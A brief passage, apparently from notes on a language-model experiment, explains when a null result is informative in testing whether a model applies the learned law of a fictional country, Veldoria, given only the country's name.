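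A null result is informative only if the model responded to the stated law in Veldoria and answered the legal questions correctly. In that case, the model has learned the law and can use it, but a country's name alone doesn't lead it to do so. If it fails the legal questions, it may not have learned the law. The problem may instead be the scene if stating Veldoria's law doesn't affect the model's response.
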